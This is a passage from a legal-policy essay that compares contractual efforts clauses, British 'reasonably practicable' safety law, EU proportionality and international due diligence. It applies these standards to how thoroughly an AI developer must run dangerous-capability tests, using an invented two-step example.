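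In *Williams v. Energy Transfer* (2017), a merger agreement required commercially reasonable efforts to secure favourable tax treatment and reasonable best efforts to complete the merger. These phrases are two rungs apart on the ladder of efforts clauses, but the Delaware Supreme Court read both as a duty to take all reasonable steps. A year later, in *Akorn v. Fresenius*, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears business disputes, discussed the ladder at length but followed *Williams*. He let Fresenius abandon its purchase of Akorn, a drug maker, for about $4.3 billion, partly because Akorn's laboratory data was seriously unreliable and it had not used commercially reasonable efforts to run its business normally. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the result.

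If even specialist judges can't say how "reasonable best" efforts differ from "commercially reasonable" efforts, an AI developer probably can't work out how long to test from the choice of adjective, and would learn more from a comparison.

### Inward and outward yardsticks

Some contracts already define effort by comparison, mostly in sales of companies with an earnout. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that has represented sellers in such disputes, explains that an earnout makes part of the price payable only if the business reaches targets after the sale. The buyer then controls the work that decides whether the seller receives that part, so the seller asks for a promise of effort. The contract can compare the buyer's effort with what the buyer does for its own similar products (an inward yardstick) or with what similar companies do (an outward yardstick).

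Delaware's Court of Chancery decided three of these cases in 2024:

| Case | Yardstick | Price | Decision in 2024 | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Himawan v. Cephalon* | Outward | $250 million, and up to $400 million more | No breach | Upheld in January 2025 |
| *SRS v. Alexion* | Outward | $400 million, and up to $800 million more | Breach | Over $180 million in damages, June 2025 |
| *Fortis v. Johnson & Johnson* | Inward | $3.4 billion, and up to $2.35 billion more | Breach | Largely upheld in January 2026 |

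Cephalon bought a small company in 2010 for an antibody that might treat a form of asthma and an inflammation of the oesophagus. The sellers would receive $200 million for each disease if the antibody was approved for it in the United States and Europe. They received the money for asthma. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected three proposals for the oesophagus condition, and Cephalon gave up on it in 2011 after spending more than $7.5 million. Teva, which had just bought Cephalon, never restarted the work.

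The contract in *Himawan v. Cephalon, Inc* (Glasscock, 2024) required the efforts of "a company with substantially the same resources and expertise" as Cephalon. The sellers pointed to some of the world's largest drug companies, including one that had successfully treated the same disease with another drug. The judge, Glasscock, had suggested a comparison with real companies before the trial, but afterwards he found it "unworkable" because no other company faced the same conditions. He instead considered whether a hypothetical company in the buyer's position would have gone ahead in its own interest. That company could count the payments to the sellers as a cost, although a Teva manager had written that they might be the "killer" for the project.

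*Williams* and *Akorn* didn't help the sellers. Glasscock noted that the clauses in those cases were meant to get a merger completed, whereas this contract gave the buyer "complete discretion" over the drug, limited only by the efforts clause. In *Himawan v. Cephalon, Inc.* (2025), the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed his decision for the reasons he had given.

*Earnouts* (2024), a post on DealLawyers.com, observes that the contract in *Alexion* also gave the buyer discretion and used the efforts clause to limit it. Alexion had bought an antibody for autoimmune diseases in 2018 and kept developing it despite a contaminated drug supply and the Covid pandemic. In July 2021 the much larger AstraZeneca bought Alexion and promised investors $500 million a year in savings. Within three weeks Alexion had paused a study that was about to treat its first patient.

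Preliminary results from another study arrived in September. They looked typical of such drugs, but Zurn (2024) found in *Shareholder Representative Services LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc* that Alexion began to describe them as new and unexpected. Two experts saw no safety concern in the results, but Alexion ended the programme in December and gave them as its main reason.

She held that ending the programme broke the promise of commercially reasonable efforts. Like Glasscock, she had found no real company in a comparable position. Goodwin's *Delaware Court Awards More Than $180 Million For Breach Of Commercially Reasonable* (2025) reports damages of more than $180 million for this breach. These were in addition to $130 million for a target that, in her view, Alexion had already reached but not paid for. Her account also applies to AI testing, because a company's reading of an ambiguous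 result may change with its business plans.

Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris, a maker of surgical robots, in 2019 and promised efforts "consistent with the usual practice" of J&J for "priority medical device products" of similar commercial potential and at a similar stage. The only such product was Velys, J&J's own robot for orthopaedic surgery. The Velys team had tight deadlines and cash bonuses for quick approvals, and it started with a simple version of the robot.

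J&J treated the main Auris robot very differently. Within days of buying Auris, it set up a contest between that robot and another J&J project, in which eight surgeons tried seven difficult procedures on both machines. More than 80 Auris employees had to leave their normal work to prepare for it. The Auris robot won, but the trial judge held that the contest alone breached the contract. J&J then merged the two projects, although it had predicted in its own documents that this would cause a year's delay. It also replaced the plan for a simple first version with a more ambitious one and cancelled the bonuses for meeting the contract's targets.

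On appeal, J&J relied on ten factors that the contract allowed it to consider, including profitability. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (LeGrow, 2026). It held that J&J could use the factors to adjust its effort within the range it gave priority devices, but not to stop treating the robot as a priority. Another clause barred J&J from considering the cost of the earnout, a type of cost that the buyer in *Himawan* was free to consider.

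J&J won one point on appeal, which removed $300 million from an award of just over $1 billion. The contract tied each regulatory target to a particular FDA procedure, and after the sale the FDA closed that procedure to the robot's first use. The trial judge treated a different procedure as equivalent, but the Supreme Court disagreed because the parties could have foreseen the change and wider wording "easily could have been drafted". The award for the later targets stood because approval through the other procedure would have reopened the original one, and J&J was obliged to take that step. The final judgment was about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the sellers' law firm.

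Similarly, a developer that promises strong efforts on one named benchmark may owe no effort on the benchmark that replaces it once the first becomes useless. But if the developer promises to find out what a model can do, it may have to take intermediate steps that the promise doesn't mention.

### How the yardsticks would apply to testing

Neither the Code nor SB 53 contains such a yardstick clause, but a regulator or court could still use the comparisons as evidence of how hard a developer tried.

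Comparing a developer's effort with its own effort elsewhere works well for AI, because a developer often tests the same model at about the same time both to advertise it and to look for dangers. An investigator could compare the staff, the computing time per attempt, the number of scaffolds tried, and what the developer did about a disappointing result. OpenAI traced its low score on the puzzle games to two settings. A company that investigates a low score on a game but accepts a low hacking score without checking it would need to explain why.

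The word "priority" mattered in the J&J case because without it the company could have compared the Auris robot with projects it had neglected. An AI developer's equivalent of Velys would be the benchmarks in its launch announcement. Bonuses would also be relevant. If engineers earn them for raising a coding score but the safety team earns none for showing that a model is more dangerous than it looked, the company probably isn't trying as hard to find dangers as to raise scores.

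Measuring a company's safety testing against its own benchmarking effort has weaknesses. A company that did little benchmarking would owe little safety testing, although few companies would accept poor advertised scores to reduce that duty. A developer could also argue that work on advertised scores improves the product and so pays for itself. Some safety work, such as undoing refusal training, has no commercial counterpart because it isn't needed to get a good result in mathematics.

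An outward yardstick would compare the developer's safety tests with those of its rivals. The AI Office could do this using their Model Reports, but it would face Glasscock's difficulty because there are few developers and they differ in size, models and customers. The comparison would also be harder than it is for drug companies, which report clinical trials fairly uniformly.

His solution, to imagine a company acting in its own interest, works badly for AI testing. It made sense for drugs because the buyer earned money if the drug succeeded, so its interests partly matched the sellers'. A developer earns money when it releases a model, and a test that finds a danger delays the release. Lawmakers require these tests because they don't trust self-interest to produce enough of them. The imaginary developer would have to give full weight to possible harm to other people, which would replace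 commercial reasonableness with a standard of public safety.

The Code's two minimum requirements for elicitation already resemble these yardsticks. One requires testing to match the scaffolds and tools of the provider's own products, which compares the provider with itself, though on equipment more than effort. The other requires testing to match the abilities of misuse actors, which compares the provider with attackers instead of rivals, so the standard doesn't fall if the whole industry tests too little.

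### Promises of effort in AI commitments

Public commitments on AI testing rarely promise a particular degree of effort. When the US government's AI Safety Institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, it described joint research and access to major new models before and after their release, but didn't say how hard either side would have to try. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models, including before deployment, without setting a level of effort for the tests.

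The "best efforts" clause in the Code covers only monitoring and forecasting. Under the English-law reading, a signatory would have to take every reasonable step to collect the information it needs for its forecasts. For testing, the Code instead requires state-of-the-art elicitation, which is a standard for the quality of the work.

Anthropic came closer to a yardstick clause in its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, which set rules for its own models. It promised to consider how much better a model might perform with the resources of a realistic attacker, such as scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting, and to do at a minimum some fine-tuning to reduce refusals. This is more useful than a bare promise of best efforts because an outsider can estimate what resources a realistic attacker has.

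### The missing bargain

A serious objection to using any of these cases for a public duty is that the parties to a contract agree on the effort and set a price for it. Auris let up to $2.35 billion of its price depend on later success, in return for J&J's promise to treat Auris's robots as priorities. When the sellers in *Himawan* complained that their clause gave them little protection, Glasscock answered that they had been "free to have bargained for more". People whose networks a hacker might attack had no chance to bargain with the developer.

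Judges also interpret efforts clauses by looking at what the parties wanted. The judges in these cases knew why Jet2 needed late flights and why Auris had worried about J&J's rival project. A court interpreting the AI Act has the purpose of the law instead, which is much broader. The act is meant to ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, but also to support innovation, so a court can't tell from its purpose alone whether ten days of testing is enough.

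The objection is strongest against cases like *Himawan* and *Woodside*, where the company won because its contract protected its commercial freedom. A developer shouldn't benefit from a freedom that another company negotiated. The objection is weaker against the signs judges use to detect a lack of effort. Whoever imposed the duty, it is evidence of poor effort if a company treats similar projects differently, pays bonuses for something else, lets its staff change how they read the data when that is convenient, or never tries a reasonable step within its control.

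SB 53 is unusual because the developer writes its own framework without negotiating it with anyone. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. A court might do the same with a framework, although the Attorney General isn't a party to it and a civil penalty may call for more caution than a claim for damages.

### Steps A and B by each yardstick

Under the inward yardstick, step A depends on what the developer did in its other tests. If it used the better scaffold for the coding scores in its launch announcement, then it had the scaffold, knew how to run it, and left it out of the hacking test to save $50,000. That would be about as clear a breach as the J&J case. If it used no such scaffold in any of its tests, the developer would meet the yardstick.

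Step B has no exact counterpart among advertised tests, so an investigator would need a more general comparison. The investigator could ask whether the developer usually finds and removes anything other than ability that holds an advertised score down. If it does, it should have done the same with refusals. The $400,000 should also be compared with the developer's spending on advertised scores. If the developer spent $2 million on those scores for the same release, a total of $600,000 for a hacking test with step B would hardly be extravagant.

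Comparison with similar companies also supports step A. We don't know how many rivals used the scaffold, but a company with similar resources would have had little reason not to use a cheap public tool that raised the score by 12 points.

The rivals are split two to three on step B. The other companies in *Himawan* had also made different choices, and the judge used them only to support a conclusion he had reached on other grounds. If the developer is compared with a company that looks after its own profits, it would probably win, because step B is expensive and might delay the release. If that company also had to count the harm to outsiders, the developer would probably lose, because step B would have put the model over the threshold. If the developer's emails suggested that the team skipped step B because it feared the result, the developer would be in much the same position as Alexion.

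The developer could still argue that step A wouldn't have changed its decision. Under the Canadian principle, that argument wouldn't excuse the lack of effort, but it might well reduce what the developer had to pay.

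## When the cost of further testing excuses stopping

In the example test, Step B would have cost the developer $400,000, twice what it spent on the whole test. The contract cases protect a company from ruinous expense, but they don't show how to decide when one more precaution costs too much. British safety law sets a standard for that decision. An employer must protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means the employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. EU law limits costs through the principle of proportionality, and scholars disagree about how far cost should count under the AI Act.

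### From a mine road to the 1974 Act

A miner's widow brought the leading case after part of an underground road collapsed and killed her husband. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required a mine owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure, according to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017). The owner could escape liability only by proving that this wasn't reasonably practicable.

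Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". Before any accident happens, the owner has to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it. The law excuses the owner only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk trivial compared to the sacrifice. The Coal Board lost because it hadn't proved this disproportion.

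Parliament also used the phrase "reasonably practicable" in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. The act's general duties protect employees (section 2) and third parties (section 3), and SHP (2023), a magazine for safety professionals, notes that both apply only so far as is reasonably practicable. Breaching these duties is a crime and gives an injured person no right to sue, but the textbook chapter *Reasonably practicable* explains that older civil cases such as *Edwards* still shape how lawyers understand the phrase.

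Under section 40 of the act, the accused must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In 1975 a member of parliament asked for the prosecution to carry this burden instead. The minister refused, arguing that defendants will already have considered what was practicable because the duty requires it (UK Parliament, *Health and safety breaches proof*). In 2002 the Court of Appeal held in *R v Davies* that section 40 is compatible with the presumption of innocence.

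Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 contains an equivalent of section 40. That could matter more than the wording of the duty, because much of the evidence about AI risk is so thin that whoever bears the burden of proof will often fail to meet it. The 1974 act protects health and safety, so it wouldn't cover a company whose only loss from a hacking attack was money, but AI regulators could still use its method.

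### The Commission's attack on the British limit

A European directive of 1989 requires employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work" and doesn't mention practicability. The Commission complained about Britain's practicability limit in 1997 and sued in 2005. It argued that an employer should be responsible for any harmful event at work, with a narrow exception for unforeseeable or exceptional events. It said cost could not count because, under the directive's preamble, safety "should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations". Britain replied that its defence was narrow and that its courts ignored the employer's finances.

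In June 2007 the European Court of Justice dismissed the case. It held that the directive doesn't require countries to make employers liable without fault. The Commission also argued that the British clause weakened the duty itself. But it had conceded that workplaces don't have to be free of risk and that an employer may find some risks too small to need any precaution. The court held that the Commission hadn't explained clearly enough what the duty required, and so hadn't proved that Britain fell short of it.

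Stewart (2007), in *The Oracle has spoken*, complained of the judgment's "Delphic obscurity". He read it as creating a duty to take particular measures rather than to achieve safety, and thought it left open how to interpret the many British regulations that implement other directives. He also found the dispute odd, because the defence hardly ever succeeds for employers under section 2. Ireland had already settled the matter by keeping the phrase but redefining it to match the directive's narrow exception.

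AI developers should be careful about relying on this case. The court let Britain keep its limit but never held that European safety duties include such a limit. The Commission lost because it had not proved its case, which was also why it had lost to Britain ten years earlier over the development risks defence.

### How the British regulator counts

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces the 1974 act and publishes the guidance it gives its inspectors. Its *ALARP "at a glance"* (ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable") starts from the presumption that the employer will take a precaution even if it costs somewhat more than the benefit, whereas an ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends a precaution only if the benefits exceed the costs. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an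 explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

Most cases are less obvious, so inspectors use a "disproportion factor", which is how many times greater than the benefits the costs may be before the disproportion is gross. HSE has no formula for this factor, and the courts have given it no authoritative guidance. Its nuclear inspectors start from figures that HSE gave a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station in 1987. These are up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public, and 10 for high risks to the public.

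The benefits also need a monetary value. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* values a prevented death at £1,336,800 in 2003 prices, and at twice that if the cause is cancer. In a presentation for pipeline operators, *CBA to demonstrate ALARP update*, Goodfellow (2025) puts the basic figure at about £2 million, adjusted for inflation.

The checklist gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Multiplying the value of preventing these deaths and injuries by the annual chance and the 25 years gives a benefit of £9,283 for removing the danger completely. HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely here, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000. It would have to justify using a lower factor.

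Under HSE's rules on costs, an AI developer's ability to pay would be irrelevant, so a struggling firm would owe the same precautions as a rich one. The developer could count only the cost of what the precaution needs, without "gold plating", and would have to subtract any savings the precaution brings.

A company can count lost production as a cost, but if the production is only postponed, it can count little more than the interest lost on the delayed income. An AI developer would say that a delayed release loses sales permanently, because rivals soon overtake any model. That is probably right, but HSE also expects companies to fit safety work into planned downtime where they can. A developer that could have run step B while its staff prepared the launch shouldn't count the delay as a cost.

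A company must follow recognised good practice or do something else that is clearly at least as effective, and it can't use cost-benefit analysis to avoid this. Good practice here means standards that HSE has accepted as satisfying the law. A practice that a whole industry follows may fall short of those standards, and HSE tells inspectors not to enforce a higher standard just because a few firms have adopted it. On this approach, the others wouldn't have to use step B just because the two rivals did. But if a technology is too new to have established good practice, the company has to compare risk and cost directly, still with the presumption in favour of the precaution.

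### A calculation for step B

Suppose that in March 2026 the developer had estimated the value of step B as follows (the figures are invented). Step B has a 1 in 10 chance of revealing that the model has crossed the danger threshold. If nobody notices a crossing, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that does $1 billion of harm. Acting on the result would halve that chance.

The expected harm from an unnoticed crossing is therefore $1 million, and noticing the crossing and acting on it saves $500,000. Step B has a 1 in 10 chance of revealing a crossing, so its expected benefit is $50,000. It costs $400,000, which is 8 times that benefit. Step B is therefore required under a disproportion factor of 10, but not under a factor of 3 or under plain cost-benefit analysis.

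The factor of 10 has better support. The people at risk are mostly members of the public, and HSE was prepared to consider a factor of up to 10 for an explosion that would cause about £37 million of total harm by HSE's own valuations. Damage of $1 billion is around 20 times as much, although it is less likely than the explosion in the invented figures.

Even with a factor of 3, the developer's calculation might not convince an inspector. HSE warns that some inputs may be wrong by a factor of 3 or more, so it doesn't find a result compelling if the ratio exceeds the permitted factor by less than that margin, unless the company already used extreme values for those inputs. The developer's ratio of 8 falls within the margin because it is only 2.7 times the permitted factor.

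The inputs for step B are far less certain than those for a chemical plant. Engineers can estimate the chance of an explosion from records of how often valves and pumps fail. No comparable record exists for billion-dollar attacks by AI models, so the 1 in 1,000 is a guess. The table shows how changing one figure at a time affects the answer.

| Change | Expected benefit | Cost divided by benefit |
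|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | 8 |
| Chance of an attack is 1 in 100 | $500,000 | 0.8 |
| Chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000 | $5,000 | 80 |
| Chance of revealing a crossing is 1 in 3 | $167,000 | 2.4 |
| Acting on the result removes a tenth of the risk, not half | $10,000 | 40 |

Step B is a bargain if the estimate is 1 in 100 and a waste of money if it is 1 in 10,000, but nobody could show that the first estimate is better than the second. HSE asks for a sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs in this way, and doesn't accept a cost-benefit analysis as a company's only argument. Under section 40, the developer would have to prove that the cost was disproportionate, so the uncertainty would count against it. The danger is that a regulator could justify almost any test by imagining a large enough disaster.

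A further difficulty is that SB 53 treats more than 50 deaths or serious injuries as catastrophic, just as it does $1 billion of damage, but 50 deaths valued at £2 million each come to only £100 million. If that figure replaces the $1 billion, the ratio for step B rises from 8 to roughly 60, and the step wouldn't be required under any factor HSE mentions. HSE partly allows for this by giving extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, but it doesn't say how much.

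Economists have a more basic objection to the gross disproportion test. *ALARP—What does it really mean?* explains that conventional analysis approves a safety measure only if its benefits at least equal its costs, while gross disproportion can require one that costs substantially more. Money spent on a measure that costs eight times its benefit might well prevent more harm elsewhere, for example by improving security for the model's users. HSE answers that the bias towards safety partly compensates for imprecise estimates. This argument applies more strongly to AI than to most factories, because the estimates for AI are much worse.

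Hindsight can also distort the calculation. A court would know that step B gives a score of 55%, which is above the threshold. If the court treated that result as certain rather than as a 1 in 10 chance, the benefit would be $500,000 and the ratio 0.8, so the developer would fail even a plain cost-benefit test. Asquith's rule prevents this because it requires the weighing to be done as of a time before the accident.

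### A test helps only if someone acts on it

Unlike a mine prop, which holds up the roof by itself, a capability test reduces risk only if the developer acts on the result by strengthening a safeguard, limiting access or delaying the release. The assumption that acting on the result halves the risk therefore matters as much as the chance of finding something. Whether that assumption holds depends on how the developer releases the model. If people can download it, they can remove most safeguards, and withholding it may be the only effective response.

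If the developer would release the model whatever the score, step B has no safety benefit, so its cost is grossly disproportionate. But a developer shouldn't be able to escape a duty to test by planning to ignore the results. The sensible solution is to assume that the developer follows its own framework, in which 50% counts as dangerous. This fits the 2007 case, in which Britain described the assessment under its law as purely objective.

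The calculation also leaves out some benefits. The result of step B would help the developer set its safety margin for the next model, and the AI Office could use it to judge other companies' tests. Part of the $400,000 might also pay for a procedure that the developer can reuse. If $200,000 went to that procedure and the developer used it on four models, step B would cost $250,000 per model and the ratio would fall to 5. However, the calculation also leaves out the cost of a false alarm, which could delay a harmless model.

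### Proportionality as a limit on the regulator

In EU law, proportionality limits what public authorities can demand, so a provider would use it to resist a request from the AI Office. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, by Carlos Mougan and 21 colleagues (*Science*, February 2026), is the most detailed attempt to apply the principle to capability tests. Nine of them list the AI Office as an affiliation, and two work at the Commission's research centre. The paper grew out of workshops that the AI Office convened, but the views in it are not necessarily the Commission's.

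The principle has three parts, and Mougan and colleagues explain what each would mean for an evaluation:

- *Suitability.* The evaluation must give enough information about the risk. It should be realistic, sensitive to changes in the model's performance, specific to the risk, and scientifically rigorous.
- *Necessity.* No other evaluation may be at least as effective with a lower burden. The burden includes money, computing power and staff time, and also intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of the model.
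- *Balancing.* The burden must not clearly outweigh the value of the information.

They picture each evaluation method as a curve on a graph of burden against effectiveness. Each method is a curve because testers can run it with better scaffolds or more samples, which usually makes it more informative and more expensive. The best points across all the curves form a frontier, where no alternative gives equally good information with less burden. An evaluation away from the frontier fails the necessity test. Balancing then means choosing a point on the frontier.

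As an example they take a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software, and they compare three existing evaluations:

| Evaluation | How it works | What it can show | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Points the model to code with planted flaws | A failure is informative; a success is weak evidence of risk | Low |
| BountyBench | Sets a wider range of tasks, closer to experts' working conditions | Gradual changes in ability, and how the model fails | Several systems to set up and run |
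| CyberGym | Uses a larger and more varied set of flaws | Realistic results with greater statistical certainty | Apparently the highest |

Each of the three methods is the cheapest way to reach some level of effectiveness, so all three are on the frontier. A regulator might begin with HonestCyberEval and require one of the others only if there were signs of higher risk. The precautionary principle supports continuing to test until the evaluators are confident enough in their estimate.

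The cheap first stage works only if failure reflects a lack of ability. A model with refusal training might decline the tasks in HonestCyberEval. Mougan and colleagues require the model to fail "convincingly and unambiguously", and a refusal does not meet that standard. The AI Office could therefore argue that the March test was unsuitable without step B. This argument would help the AI Office considerably, because balancing begins only once a test has reached the minimum level of effectiveness. But the paper leaves defining that minimum to further research.

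If the March test was suitable, the necessity test doesn't help much either. The developer could have run the original test for $200,000, added step A for a total of $250,000, or added step B for a total of $600,000. Each option costs more and reveals more than the one before, so all three could lie on the frontier. Choosing between them requires balancing, which Mougan and colleagues call an open challenge that needs a "scientifically grounded normative judgment", and they offer no equivalent of the disproportion factor.

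Unlike HSE, they think the regulator should weigh the burden of testing against the provider's size and capacity. On their view, a small company could argue to the EU regulator that it can't afford a test, but a British inspector would not accept that argument. The company in the example, however, is a large frontier developer under SB 53, so its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and step B would cost less than 0.1% of that. They would also consider how far a provider's constraints are "self-inflicted", so a developer that set itself a tight launch date could hardly object that step B took too long.

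### Whether the AI Act requires reasonableness

Scholars have argued about cost mainly under Article 9 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and not the general-purpose models in Article 55. The Commission's first draft required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino called this unworkable, because a provider can always add one more precaution and needs to know where to stop.

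Fraser and Bello y Villarino based their argument on medical devices, where EU law used the same phrase. In 2010 the Commission objected to a technical standard that treated the phrase as equivalent to "as low as reasonably practicable". The standards body then clarified that economic considerations could not be taken into account in Europe. The bodies that certify devices complained that they no longer knew when a manufacturer had done enough. Some consultants told clients to keep considering costs but put the analysis in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought that an open test of reasonableness would produce more honest decisions, and they suggested the British standard as a compromise.

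Advocates of a precautionary rule reply that a reasonableness standard leaves the decision to companies that profit from a low estimate of the risk. It also requires those companies to judge how much danger the public should accept, which is a political question. Under a strict rule, companies at least know that saving money is no excuse. Fraser and Bello y Villarino took these objections seriously, but answered that the law can give cost less weight than risk and resolve doubts in favour of caution, as the gross disproportion test does, and that regulators and affected groups should help set the limits.

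The final text of Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" and to leave only residual risk that is "judged to be acceptable". The article covers only risks that providers can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. But lawmakers didn't adopt Parliament's proposal that the residual risk be "reasonably judged" acceptable. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, nevertheless reads Article 9 as applying the British standard, which would require providers to reduce risk until any further step would be grossly disproportionate.

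This is a sensible way to run a safety system, but the wording gives it limited support. Teichmann treats "as far as possible" as synonymous with the British standard, but the Commission rejected that equivalence for medical devices. *Edwards* also distinguishes what is reasonably practicable from what is physically possible, and "technically feasible" sounds closer to the second. The Commission has opposed cost limits in both workplace safety and medical devices, so a provider would be unwise to assume it will accept one here.

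Article 55 mentions neither feasibility nor acceptable risk, so a developer of general-purpose models has to rely on proportionality. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary", which covers two of the three parts of the principle but not balancing. A signatory could still cite the Code's recitals, which refer to proportionality as a whole, and the general principle binds the AI Office in any case.

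### What steps A and B would have to promise

The invented figures also give the minimum chance of revealing a crossing that each step needed before the law would require it. Finding a crossing is worth $500,000 in avoided harm, so that minimum depends only on the step's cost and the disproportion factor.

| Step | Plain cost-benefit analysis | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ($50,000) | 10% | 3.3% | 1% |
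| B ($400,000) | 80% | 27% | 8% |

Step A would be hard to refuse under either factor. It would have raised the score only to 42%, below the threshold, but the developer couldn't have known that in advance. The developer would have struggled to prove that a much better scaffold had less than a 1 in 100 chance of raising the score from 30% to above 50%.

Step B was a closer decision on the original test's evidence, but step A would have given the developer more evidence. A score of 42% from a model that still refused some tasks would have made a crossing much more likely. If the chance rose from 1 in 10 to 1 in 3, the ratio for step B would fall to 2.4, and even a factor of 3 would require step B. The staged approach of Mougan and colleagues leads to the same result, because a higher score at one stage justifies a more expensive test at the next. By skipping step A ($50,000), the developer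 also avoided the result that would have made step B ($400,000) hard to refuse.

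## Due diligence in international law: a duty that tightens with knowledge and risk

The standards discussed so far bind companies, and governments mostly enforce them. International law also sets a standard of effort for governments. A state must use due diligence to prevent people in its territory from harming people in other countries, but it doesn't have to guarantee that no such harm occurs. This is an obligation of conduct, like the testing duties in the Code. International courts have made it far more demanding since the nineteenth century, mostly without new wording, which shows how an open phrase can require more as a technology develops. The duty may also determine whether a regulator is itself at fault for accepting a weak capability test.

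### From the *Alabama* to Srebrenica

In 1862, during the American Civil War, a shipyard near Liverpool built a warship, the *Alabama*, for the Confederacy. American diplomats warned the neutral British government, but the ship sailed before officials acted and went on to destroy dozens of Union merchant ships. The treaty that later sent the dispute to arbitration referred expressly to due diligence, according to *Due Diligence in International Law*, a talk by Ridings (2025), the lawyer studying the subject for the UN's International Law Commission.

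In 1872 the arbitrators ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million. They held that a neutral government must take care in "exact proportion" to the risk its failure would create for the countries at war. They also rejected Britain's excuse that its laws gave it too little power to stop the ship. By the same reasoning, a government today couldn't excuse itself by saying its parliament had never passed a law on AI testing.

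In a 1949 case about mines that had damaged British warships in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used against the rights of other states. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, derives two conditions from this case. The state must know of the possible harm, and there must be a real possibility that reasonable action would prevent or reduce it. Showing that the danger came from a state's territory doesn't prove that the state knew about it.

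*Bosnia v Serbia* (2007) extended the duty beyond a state's own territory. The court held that Serbia hadn't committed the genocide at Srebrenica but had failed in its duty to prevent it. How much a state must do depends on its "capacity to influence effectively" the people likely to commit the crime, and Serbia had close political, military and financial links with them. Serbia couldn't defend itself by arguing that its efforts would have failed anyway. But Bosnia received no compensation, because it hadn't proved that Serbia's efforts would have prevented the killings. The Canadian judge in the best-efforts case similarly distinguished breaking a promise from causing a loss.

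### How impact assessments became compulsory

Argentina sued Uruguay over two pulp mills planned beside a river the countries share. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the judges wrote that an environmental impact assessment "may now be considered a requirement under general international law" if an industrial project could do significant harm across a border. A state that skips the assessment hasn't exercised due diligence. The judges based the requirement on its wide acceptance among states, so the rule came from common practice rather than the latest science.

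They let each state decide what the assessment covers, but it must be done before the project starts, and monitoring must follow. An equivalent rule for AI would require a capability test before release, but it wouldn't determine whether ten working days are enough for the test.

States that sponsor deep-sea mining companies must "ensure" that the companies follow the rules. *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an opinion from a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), interprets this as a duty to make the "best possible efforts" rather than guarantee that every company will comply. This supports reading "ensure" in the Code's elicitation rules as an obligation of conduct too.

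The chamber added that measures once sufficient may become "not diligent enough" as knowledge advances, and that riskier activities need more care. It applied this to rules from 2000 on one type of mineral, which required contractors to use the best technology available to them. Rules from 2010 on another type required "best environmental practices". The chamber held that the older rules, although nobody had amended them, should follow the newer ones unless there was a specific reason against it.

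The standard of evidence needed to trigger the duty has also fallen. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter, under a principle that covered only serious injury shown by "clear and convincing evidence". By 2011 a state had to respond to "plausible indications of potential risks" even if the science was incomplete. The two cases aren't quite comparable, because the first concerned damage that had already happened, but the trend is clear enough.

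### The climate opinions

In May 2024 the same tribunal called the standard of due diligence "stringent" in an opinion on greenhouse gases and the oceans. It warned that due diligence isn't "an obligation which depends largely on the discretion of a State", as quoted in a Columbia Law School blog.

The International Court of Justice used the same adjective in its climate opinion of July 2025. Both opinions are advisory, so they don't bind states as a judgment would, but they carry great authority. The court justified the strict standard by the nature of the risk, which it considered "indisputably established". It also repeated a passage from its 1997 judgment about dams on the Danube, which held that states must give weight to new standards even "when continuing with activities begun in the past".

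As Ridings points out, neither court explained what a stringent standard requires beyond a lower one. The adjective may therefore be as unhelpful as the American ladder of efforts clauses, and the factors that the judges listed are more useful:

| Factor | How it changes the duty | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability and severity of harm | The duty becomes stricter as either rises | The court gives no scale |
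| Scientific knowledge | New findings can raise the standard, and states must actively look for them | A state that can't obtain or use the science may have an excuse |
| Available technology | States should use what is readily available | Cost can matter, depending on the state's means |
| The state's capacity | A richer and more expert state owes more | A lack of means doesn't justify undue delay |
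| Rules and standards | Current ones count, including some that aren't binding | The court doesn't say how much weight each has |
| Precaution | Uncertainty is no reason to wait | The usual formula covers only "cost-effective" measures against serious or irreversible damage |

The court did not assign weights to these factors or offer anything like HSE's disproportion factor. It held that a judge should apply them "objectively", but two judges doing so could still reach different answers. The treatment of capacity also differs from British safety law, where an employer's ability to pay is irrelevant. International courts have not been consistent on capacity either. In 2011 the chamber held that most duties apply equally to rich and poor sponsoring states, because companies might otherwise move to whichever country supervised them least. An AI developer could also move to a country with weaker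 supervision.

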